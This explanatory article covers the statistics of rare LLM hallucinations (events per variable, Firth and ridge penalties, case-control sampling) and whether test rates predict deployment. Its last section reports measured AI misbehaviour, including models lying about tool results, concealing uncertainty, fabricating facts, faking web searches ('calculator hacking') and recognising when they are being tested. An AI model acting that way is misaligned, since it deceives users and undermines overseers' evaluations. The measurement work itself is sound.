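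How high the EPV must be also depends on what the regression is for. A researcher looking for causes needs accurate coefficients, whereas a developer who wants to send risky claims to a human checker needs accurate predictions. *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction by simulating models with different EPVs, event rates, numbers of features and effect sizes. In these simulations, EPV was only weakly related to how well a model predicted new cases. The number of features, the total sample size and the event rate together were a better guide.

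### Calculating a minimum sample

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replace the rule with a calculation for each case. One of their criteria limits overfitting, which is when a model learns accidents of its sample and so makes predictions that are too extreme for new data. Let *q* be the number of coefficients and *R*² the Cox–Snell measure of how much the features explain. The sample has to be large enough that the coefficients would need to shrink by no more than 10% to suit new data:

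*n* = *q*/((*S* − 1) · ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)), with *S* = 0.9

For an outcome with a 1% rate, this *R*² can't exceed about 0.106. If the eight features achieve 15% of that maximum, the formula requires about 4,500 claims, including 45 hallucinations, or 5.6 per coefficient. If they achieve only 5%, it requires about 13,600 claims and 17 hallucinations per coefficient. Weaker features require more data because chance patterns in the sample are larger relative to the real signal. Choosing the right sample size therefore requires some idea of how predictable hallucinations are, which is hard to know in advance for ordinary output.

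In one of their medical examples, Riley and colleagues calculate a minimum of 23 events per coefficient, more than twice the old rule's minimum. They also recommend checking that the sample gives precise estimates for the features of most interest, particularly if some categories contain few events. The 100 claims without citations would fail that check whatever the overall EPV.

Testing a finished model on new data also takes many events. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) consider a model that predicts the failure of mechanical heart valves, with an expected event rate of 1.8%. They calculate that researchers need at least 9,835 patients to test it, including 177 whose valves fail. Those 177 failures are nearly nine times the 20 events in the running example.

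Clustered data may need a higher EPV. In *A simulation study of sample size*, Wynants, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2015) simulated patients grouped by hospital, with within-hospital correlations of 0, 5% and 20%. They recommend an EPV of at least 10, and say that up to 50 may be necessary if the researcher also uses the data to select features. Claims are grouped by answer in the same way, although there are normally far more patients per hospital than claims per answer.

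Medical researchers often miss these targets. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reviewed prediction studies published in July 2020. Of the 94 studies for which a minimum sample size could be calculated, 73% used fewer patients than the minimum. The median shortfall was 75 events.

The rule is also easy to apply to the wrong number. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a clinical study, planned for ten patients per feature instead of ten events. It had 115 patients, but only 18 had the outcome of interest, so its regression with six features had an EPV of three. The paper acknowledges this and presents the regression as exploratory. Someone who counted the 2,000 claims in the running example would make the same mistake, with 250 claims per feature but only 2.5 hallucinations. Counting the judge's 58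 flags would also be wrong, because it would raise the apparent EPV to 7.2 without adding any real hallucinations.

### Simulations at 1% and 0.5%

Most work on EPV concerns outcomes much more common than hallucinations in ordinary use. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) includes simulations at comparably low rates. Chang generated 1,000 data sets for each setting and counted how often ordinary logistic regression became unstable. A fit counted as unstable if the data contained only one outcome, if the software did not converge, or if the coefficients or predictions became extremely large.

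| Features | Event rate | Observations | Average events | Unstable fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 100 | 9.8 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1% | 500 | 5.0 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 2,000 | 19.7 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 80.1% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 | 32.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 10.0 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1% | 500 | 5.0 | 96.2% |
| 20 | 1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 79.9% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 | 99.7% |
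| 20 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5.0 | 95.7% |

With three features and about ten events, the regression gave unstable fits in just under 2% of data sets, whether the event rate was 10% or 0.5%. With 20 features and five events, it gave unstable fits in about 96% of data sets at both 1% and 0.5%. These comparisons are good evidence that stability depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the event rate. The number of features also matters a great deal, since five events gave unstable fits in only 8.9% of data sets when there were three features. With 50 features, fits were unstable in essentially every data set at every setting.

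Chang found a similar pattern in real data, using random samples from a large American health insurance study in which 1.5% of people rated their own health as poor. With six features and samples of 1,000, which contained about 15 events on average, 3.5% of fits were unstable. Adding the features' squares and products brought the total to 27 features, and 99.6% of fits were then unstable. An analyst studying hallucinations might easily add such terms, for example to test whether long answers are especially risky when the topic is obscure.

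The running example has as many events as the safest setting in the table, so a regression with three features would probably produce finite estimates. They could still be imprecise. The calculation behind the odds ratio of 1.87 is stable, yet its interval runs from 0.74 to 4.70. Separation can also occur much more easily with a yes-or-no feature that applies to only a few claims, such as a missing citation, than with Chang's simulated features, which were continuous with a bell-shaped distribution.

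### Too few cases in two studies of models

Researchers who study language models face the same shortage and sometimes respond by dropping data. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) studied whether correct answers resemble one another more than hallucinated ones do. They asked ten small models 200 factual questions, such as who won a tennis tournament in a given year, and collected 150 answers to each question from each model. The comparison required several answers of each kind, so they dropped a question for a given model if it had fewer than five correct answers or fewer than five hallucinated ones. This removed 22.3% of the questions on average, ranging from 12% to 41.5% across models.

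Hallucinations made up about 81% of the answers in this study, so correct answers were usually the scarce class. Ricco and colleagues also used discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, rather than regression. Both methods have much the same need for enough examples of each class, and that need would be far harder to meet in ordinary use. If a model hallucinated in 1% of its answers to every question, about 98% of questions would have fewer than five hallucinations in 150 answers, and the same filter would drop them.

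Dropping those questions also limits what the study can show about causes. Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve knowledge the model has, not from a lack of knowledge. They kept questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly, because they wanted to study cases where it had the knowledge. But when a model almost never gets a question right, missing knowledge is the most likely explanation. A sample without such questions can show that retrieval failures occur, but not that they are the main cause of hallucination.

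In another study, missing events looked like a real effect. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small models use a software tool repeatedly and made the tool fail at eight set rates, from 20% down to 0.01%. These were planted tool failures, not hallucinations. Mao expected the models' explanations to get longer as failures became rarer, then much shorter once failures were extremely rare. In the condition that required models to explain each failure immediately, the early results seemed to show that drop.

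However, the apparent drop arose because there were no failures to explain at the three rarest rates. Of Mao's 240 combinations of model, failure rate and other conditions, 90 were at those rates, each with only 50 trials. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 trials is 0.999^50, or 95%, and it is higher at the two lower rates.

Mao then ran a second version of the experiment in which every run included a failure after a long, mostly made-up record of successes. The sharp drop disappeared once there were real responses to analyse. Explanations averaged 28.4 words at a failure rate of 5% and between 17.4 and 19.0 words at the three lowest rates, so Mao revised the finding to a rise followed by a plateau.

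A regression on 210 failures didn't confirm even that shape. It predicted explanation length from the logarithm of the failure rate and its square, and the squared term, which would capture a rise and fall, was far from significant (*p* = 0.81). All the failures at the three rarest rates came from the second version of the experiment, and all the others came from the first. Rarity and version were so strongly correlated (−0.93) that the regression could barely separate their effects, and more failures from the same two versions wouldn't remove that correlation.

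## What can make regression on rare failures usable?

Finding more hallucinated claims is the only fix that adds information about what causes hallucinations. Other fixes make better use of the 20 a researcher already has. They keep coefficients finite, reduce bias or save work, but leave most of the uncertainty. Some also shift the average predicted probability, so a model that is good for studying causes can give the wrong prevalence.

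### More failures and fewer features

A judge can reduce the number of claims people must check to find the 90 or so hallucinated ones needed to compare topics. In 10,000 ordinary claims, the judge from the running example would flag 90 of the 100 hallucinated claims and 198 sound ones, so people would check only 288 claims to confirm 90 hallucinations. The larger sample can also improve the prevalence estimate, as long as people also check a sample of the unflagged claims.

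If collecting more failures is too expensive, the researcher can use fewer features. Combining features sometimes helps. For example, three yes-or-no signs of an obscure topic can be added up into a score from 0 to 3, which needs one coefficient instead of three. This assumes that each sign matters equally.

The researcher should choose the features before seeing which claims failed, because picking the ones that look important afterwards brings back the false positives and exaggerated effects described earlier. However, omitting a feature can make the results misleading. If questions on obscure topics get longer answers and only length affects failure, a regression without length will attribute its effect to topic. Dropping features doesn't affect the prevalence estimate, which is still the sample's overall failure rate.

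### Firth's penalty

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed adding a term to the log-likelihood, the quantity that ordinary logistic regression maximises. The penalised version is

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ ln |I(β)|

Here ℓ(β) is the ordinary log-likelihood and |I(β)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data would determine the coefficients if β were their true values. Each claim contributes to the matrix in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its predicted probability of being hallucinated. That product is largest at π = ½ and approaches zero as π approaches 0 or 1.

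Ordinary regression has no finite coefficient for a missing citation, because all 100 uncited claims were sound, but Firth's penalty gives one. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that the determinant falls to zero as any coefficient goes to infinity, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others. The logarithm of the determinant then goes to minus infinity. The log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so the total must peak where the coefficients are finite.

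For a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's method amounts to adding half a claim to each cell of the two-by-two table. The counts become 0.5 hallucinated and 100.5 sound for claims without a citation, and 20.5 and 1,880.5 for the other 1,900. The odds ratio is then 0.46. Its 95% interval, calculated from the penalised likelihood, runs from about 0.004 to a little over 3, so the finite estimate is no evidence that uncited claims are less likely to be hallucinated.

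Kosmidis and Firth show the benefit of Firth's penalty with basketball results. By early December 2014, the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games that season. Ordinary regression software estimated their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs at −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. A reader who took those numbers at face value would have found no clear difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games. With Firth's penalty, both the estimate and its standard error were finite.

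The penalty also removes most of the exaggeration that comes from having few events. In the comparison of obscure and familiar topics, it lowers the odds ratio from 1.87 to 1.81.

However, the determinant is largest when every predicted probability is ½, so the penalty pulls predictions in that direction. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, give a rough formula for the resulting average prediction. With *k* events among *n* observations and *q* coefficients besides the intercept, it is about

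(*k* + (*q* + 1)/2)/(*n* + *q* + 1)

If 20 of 2,000 claims are hallucinated, the observed rate is 1%. With the penalty, the average prediction is about 1.05% with one feature and 1.22% with eight, which overstates the observed rate by 22%. The distortion is worst with few hallucinations and many features, which is when a researcher is most likely to need the penalty.

### Correcting the average prediction

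Puhr and colleagues propose two ways to bring the average prediction back to the observed rate.

**FLIC** (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps Firth's coefficients and re-estimates only the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood.

Firth's penalty is equivalent to adding fractional made-up observations to the data. **FLAC** (Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate) adds these observations explicitly, with an extra feature that marks them as made up, and then runs an ordinary regression. This feature accounts for the made-up observations' higher failure rate.

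In a small example, 5 of 100 people without a risk factor had the event, as did 1 of 5 people with the risk factor.

| Method | Predicted without the factor | Predicted with it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5% | 20% | 5.71% |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25% | 6.38% |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% |

They then simulated 45 scenarios with ten features, event rates from 1% to 10% and more than 20 expected events in each. Firth's method was most biased with 500 observations, a 5% event rate and features that had no effect. It overstated the event rate by 19.4%, giving an average of about 6% instead of the observed 5%. At a 1% rate with 3,000 observations and weak effects, the overstatement was 17.9%. The overstatements are similar because the two cases have similar numbers of events, 25 and 30 on average.

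FLIC and FLAC had no bias in the average prediction because both methods force that average to match the observed event rate. Their predictions for individual observations also improved, which is a more useful result. The typical error (root mean squared error) was up to 16.2% lower with FLIC than with Firth's method, and up to 23.4% lower with FLAC.

Ordinary regression can underestimate the probability of rare events. To correct this, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend averaging each prediction over the uncertainty in the coefficients. In the simulations by Puhr and colleagues, this method overstated the event rate by exactly twice as much as Firth's, up to 38.8%.

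For estimating prevalence, FLIC and FLAC only remove the bias that Firth's penalty introduces. Both return the 1% that the researcher could get by dividing 20 by 2,000, with an interval no narrower than the one from that simple calculation.

### Ridge penalties and priors

A **ridge penalty** discourages large coefficients directly:

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) − (λ/2) · Σβ²

The larger λ is, the more the coefficients shrink towards zero. The sum normally leaves out the intercept, so the average prediction still equals the observed rate.

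Software usually chooses λ by cross-validation, which means leaving out some observations, predicting them from the rest, and keeping the λ that predicts best. With few events this can go badly wrong. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, give two data sets of 100 observations, generated with a true coefficient of 1. In both, 80 observations have a certain feature, and 9 of those are events. The 20 without the feature include no events in one data set and one event in the other, which is the only difference between the two.

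| Method | Coefficient with no event among the 20 | Coefficient with one event among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ from cross-validation | No meaningful estimate | 0.06 |
| Ridge, λ fixed in advance | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| Firth | 1.70 | 0.55 |

Cross-validation selected the weakest available penalty for one data set and the strongest for the other. Šinkovec and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the penalty strength, λ, in advance, based on a judgement of how large the effects could plausibly be.

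A ridge penalty of strength λ is mathematically the same as a Bayesian normal prior on each coefficient, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. If a researcher is 95% sure that an odds ratio lies between ¼ and 4, the variance is (ln 4/1.96)², or about 0.5, so λ is 2. A more cautious range of 1/16 to 16 gives λ = ½. Applying the narrower prior to the comparison of topics lowers the odds ratio from 1.87 to about 1.54 and changes the interval from 0.74–4.70 to about 0.72–3.32. The interval narrows only because of the prior, so a reader who thinks the prior is too narrow has no reason to accept the narrower interval.

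*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) recommends a prior with longer tails, the Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5. This prior gives a 50% probability that an odds ratio lies between about 1/12 and 12, so it mainly rules out absurd values. In the simulations by Puhr and colleagues, the average prediction under this prior stayed within 0.3% of the observed event rate.

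Ridge regression, with λ chosen from the data, had the smallest errors in individual predictions in 44 of those 45 scenarios. Puhr and colleagues simulated more events than Šinkovec and colleagues and left out the few data sets with separation, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Ridge was also erratic in its calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. At a 1% event rate with weak effects, ridge's slope averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.81. FLAC's slope was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.20, but it averaged 0.58, which means its predictions were too extreme.

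Confidence intervals from ridge regression can be badly misleading. Puhr and colleagues analysed 440 heart operations, 16 of which led to complications at the site where surgeons had connected the patient to the heart-lung machine. They compared conventional access to the blood vessels with a newer closure device, adjusting for four other features.

| Method | Odds ratio for conventional access | 95% interval |
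|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.66 | 1.89 to 16.95 |
| Firth or FLIC | 5.38 | 1.88 to 15.97 |
| FLAC | 4.93 | 1.73 to 14.47 |
| Ridge | 3.10 | 2.07 to 4.64 |

Sixteen complications are too few to justify an interval as narrow as ridge's, which excludes the other three estimates. Puhr and colleagues advise against using such intervals. They suggest ridge for someone who only wants accurate predictions, and FLAC or the Cauchy prior for someone who needs valid intervals, with a slight preference for FLAC.

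### When adding features lowers the prevalence estimate

A Bayesian model can estimate the judge's error rates, the effects of several features and the prevalence of hallucinations at once, but Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bayes goes bad* that weak priors can make its prevalence estimate too low.

They were studying how many people in Melbourne had antibodies to the COVID-19 virus in late 2020. Of 4,799 blood donors, 77 (1.6%) tested positive. In separate calibration data, the test's specificity was 99.6% (797 of 800) and its sensitivity was 95.1% (97 of 102). The model adjusted for features such as postcode, age and sex so the estimate would apply to the whole city. As the researchers added features, the estimated prevalence kept falling.

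Some of the gap below 1.6% was a proper correction for false positives. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives about 1.3% with those error rates. The further decline as features accumulated was a fault in the model. It also appeared in predictions for the donors themselves, so the adjustment from donors to the city didn't cause it. The estimates stayed roughly level when the model left out the test's errors or treated its specificity as known.

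The decline came back when the model had to estimate specificity. Each weak prior seemed harmless by itself, but together they implied an increasingly strong prior about overall prevalence. That prior lowered the estimate of specificity even though the calibration data hadn't changed, so the model counted more of the 77 positives as false.

Lowering the specificity from 99.6% to 99.5% cuts the corrected prevalence from about 1.27% to 1.17%. Kuh and colleagues plot the bias but don't give a single figure for it. In their simulations with a true prevalence of 1%, the downward trend was stronger with 400 calibration samples than with 8,000. A researcher who has calibrated a judge on only 200 sound claims should therefore be especially wary of this kind of model.

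They advise building the model in layers and checking the estimate after each one. Comparing the estimate with the raw sample rate is a useful start, though the two should differ if the test makes errors. If the reason for a change isn't clear, the researcher can simulate data with a known prevalence and see whether the model recovers it.

### Sampling by outcome

Wang showed that a researcher can keep all the hallucinated claims and only a random sample of the sound ones, and lose little precision if the sample is large enough. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design.

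Keeping a fraction *f* of the sound claims divides their number by 1/*f* for every kind of claim, so the odds of hallucination rise by the same factor everywhere. In the logistic model, that adds ln(1/*f*) to the intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. King and Zeng give the correction in terms of *t*, the true prevalence, and *y*, the share of events in the sample:

corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln[((1 − *t*)/*t*) · (*y*/(1 − *y*))]

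Suppose the sample has 20 hallucinated and 20 sound claims, so *y* is 50%, and *t* is 1%. The correction is then ln 99, or about 4.6. A regression with no features has an estimated intercept of 0, which means even odds. Subtracting 4.6 from the intercept gives odds of 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%.

King and Zeng suggest collecting roughly two to five non-events per event when collecting non-events takes money or effort. They also suggest starting with equal numbers of events and non-events, then adding non-events until the intervals are narrow enough. In the comparison of topics, using two sound claims per hallucinated one would widen the interval by about 20% on the log scale, and using five would widen it by about 8%.

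*Mastering Rare Event Analysis* (Agassi, Keret and Gorfine, 2024) describes a more formal way to choose how many non-events to keep. The method uses a small pilot sample to estimate how much precision each sample size would lose. It also favours the most informative non-events over a purely random selection. It is designed to save computing time on data sets with millions of observations. It helps less when recording the features takes the most work, because it needs those features to decide which non-events to keep.

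The researcher chose the share of failures in the sample, so the prevalence, *t*, has to come from another source, such as the original 2,000 claims. The uncertainty in *t* carries over to the predicted probabilities. If the regression predicts a 2% rate for some kind of claim when *t* is 1%, the prediction ranges from about 1.3% to 3.1% over the Wilson interval for *t*, 0.65% to 1.54%. Zelig, a statistical software package, lets the user enter a lower and an upper bound for *t*. If the user enters nothing for *t*, Zelig doesn't correct for the sampling, and the odds ratios are still usable but the predicted probabilities are not.

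An alternative is to weight the observations by *t*/*y* for events and (1 − *t*)/(1 − *y*) for non-events. In the 50% sample, each hallucinated claim would count 0.02 times and each sound claim 1.98 times. King and Zeng report that weighting can work better when the sample is large and the model has the wrong form, but the usual standard errors are severely biased under weighting and need correction.

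Both methods require the hallucinated and sound claims to come from the same population. King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The two groups also differ because the patients all sought medical care. A researcher who took hallucinated claims from user complaints and sound claims from all traffic would make the same mistake. Users complain about errors they notice, and experts probably notice more of them, so user expertise could look like a cause of hallucination.

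### Provoking more failures

Harder prompts can quickly produce hundreds of hallucinations, but they change the population. Sampling by outcome keeps claims from ordinary use and raises the odds of failure in the sample by the same known factor for every kind of claim. A harder prompt may raise the odds a lot for some claims and hardly at all for others, and correcting the intercept can't undo that.

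Suppose a researcher takes away the documents that a model normally works from. The hallucination rate rises from 1.3% to 32% on obscure topics and from 0.7% to 30% on familiar ones, so the odds ratio comparing obscure with familiar topics falls from 1.87 to about 1.10. With 1,000 claims in each group, the confidence interval for the new ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.33, which is narrow but excludes the 1.87 for ordinary use. The researcher would have a precise estimate for models without documents, but might wrongly conclude that topic hardly matters in general.

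In Churilov's study of invented package names, GPT-5.4-mini did best on real questions but worst or joint worst on synthetic ones. A regression on the synthetic questions alone would therefore have given the wrong sign for some differences between models.

Provoked failures are still useful for testing the provocation. If the researcher withholds documents at random, the experiment can show whether withholding them causes hallucinations on those prompts. It can also suggest which features to examine in output from ordinary use. Estimating how often hallucinations occur would require data from ordinary use.

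### When a table is enough

With one yes-or-no feature, ordinary logistic regression only reproduces the odds ratio that anyone can calculate from four counts. With 20 failures, it is often better to publish the counts:

| Claims | Number | Hallucinated | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure topic | 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| Familiar topic | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
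| With a citation | 1,900 | 20 | 1.1% | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Without a citation | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

The table shows at once that there were only 100 claims without a citation and that their true rate could be higher than everyone else's. A regression would turn the same zero into a coefficient that depends mostly on the penalty. The odds ratio for a missing citation is 0.46 with Firth's penalty and about 0.70 with the ridge prior that puts odds ratios between ¼ and 4. The table also keeps the overall rate in view. (Its intervals treat the claims as independent.)

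An exact test can accompany the table. Here it shows that if topic made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur about 26% of the time. Logistic regression also has exact versions, but they need a lot of computer memory. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame recommend them only for samples under about 200 with very few features, preferably yes-or-no ones.

A regression is worthwhile when features tend to occur together and the researcher needs to separate their effects. If obscure topics usually get long answers, a table for topic and another for length can't show which one matters. Splitting the claims by both could, but three yes-or-no features already make eight cells, with an average of 2.5 hallucinated claims in each. A regression can work without filling every cell because it assumes that each feature has the same effect on the odds of hallucination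 regardless of the others. It still needs enough hallucinated claims in short answers on obscure topics and long answers on familiar ones, because only those claims can separate the effects of topic and length.

With only 20 failures, someone can also read them all. If three come from one answer that confused two people with the same name, reading it will reveal the cause much faster than a coefficient for topic would.

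## Does a rate measured in testing hold in deployment?

A researcher can measure a hallucination rate very precisely and still be wrong about how often a model will hallucinate after its release, because real users may ask for different things. Half of the 2,000 claims in the running example concern obscure topics, where 1.3% are hallucinated, and half concern familiar topics, where 0.7% are. Suppose the developer then builds the model into a shopping website, where only a tenth of its claims concern obscure topics. If the rate for each kind of topic stays the same, the prevalence there is

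0.1 × 1.3% + 0.9 × 0.7% = 0.76%

Checking more claims from the original mix won't correct the mistake. With 200,000 claims, the 95% interval would be narrow, from about 0.96% to 1.04%, but it would exclude the true deployment rate.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for hallucination on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often Astra's responses contained any error, and how often they repeated the error the user had reported. As with similar tests of its earlier models, OpenAI warns that the results aren't error rates in ordinary use.

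Such a set is useful for checking known problems. If an earlier model told someone that a museum opens on Mondays when it doesn't, the developer can see whether the new model makes the same mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The gains were largest at settings that give the model little time to reason.

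Choosing conversations because an older model failed on them can make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. On a test made up of the older model's 50 failures, the older model gets all 50 wrong and the newer one only 20. The newer model appears to make 60% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate overall. A test made up of the newer model's failures would make the older model look better by the same amount.

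Some of the older model's failures will also have been bad luck, and it might get those questions right on a second try. Having both models write fresh answers removes that part of the advantage, but not the part that comes from questions the older model consistently gets wrong.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in Astra's safety tests. It had other models write prompts designed to defeat the safety training of past GPT models, and says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on those prompts are therefore expected. For the hallucination test, it says only that the conversations came from users of its "prior models". If most of those conversations predate GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison with Astra may be nearly fair, but if many contain Sol's own errors, the comparison favors Astra.

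The failure rate on a hard test can also change in the opposite direction from the rate in real use, as it did on OpenAI's deception tests for GPT-5.2. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares real ChatGPT use with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such failures in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

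### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose **deployment simulation** as a better way to predict how often a new model will misbehave. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
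4. Write fixed instructions for a grading model for each kind of misbehaviour, and have it count the replies that qualify. Their share of all the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The method has the new model, *X*, reply to conversations that users began with the current model, *Y*. It uses the rate of a behaviour in those replies, r(*X* → *Y*), to forecast r(*X*), the rate when *X* is in real use. OpenAI used this kind of replay for its harassment estimate for GPT-5.5.

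The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their Thinking versions. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the deployment rates cover only part of what people do with these models.

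For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

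Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise, which matters if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

That advantage may be smaller for newer models. OpenAI later replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The difference was about 57% when tasks where either model showed such awareness were left out, so test awareness doesn't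 seem to explain Astra's better result. OpenAI treats these figures mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since customers use the models differently.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a forecast of 10 per 100,000 might really occur at 15, or at about 7. Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which means the forecasts were good at separating common behaviours from rare ones. The correlation is a weaker guide to accuracy than the typical error, because it would have been just as high if every forecast had been ten times too low.

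The simulation also predicted the direction of most large changes. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of harmful content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where the tests had found no failures for either model and so couldn't show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

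The results for GPT-5.4 look weaker when compared with simply assuming that each rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2. The table shows 7 of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each method was off.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use | Simulation's error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
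| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rate. But it greatly underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

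To compare the two methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the real result. If a behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

−[*K* · ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) · ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

Lower scores are better, and the true rate gives the lowest score on average. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The results therefore did not support the study's main hypothesis, that simulation would beat that assumption (*p* = 0.66).

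The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of 11 comparisons where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of 9 where they had changed less. This is encouraging, since large changes matter most, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed. Before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours those will be.

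### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. That gives a rate between the forecast and the real one, so the total error splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)]

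The first factor on the right compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares the same model's simulated and real replies in the same kind of conversation, so it measures how realistic the simulation is. The two can cancel, so that if the older conversations doubled the rate and the simulation's other flaws halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by accident.

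Most of the largest errors came from unrealistic simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate realistically, because a web search repeated a month later can return different pages.

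If a simulation's search tool is faulty, the measured hallucination rate could be far too high even if the simulated conversations are representative. On OpenAI's everyday prompts, search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2's answers that contained errors.

The replay also covers only one reply. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more in later turns as they built on their earlier mistakes. In a replay, the old model made any earlier mistakes in the conversation, and the new one might have made different ones. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but those experiments concerned the behaviours they were tracking.

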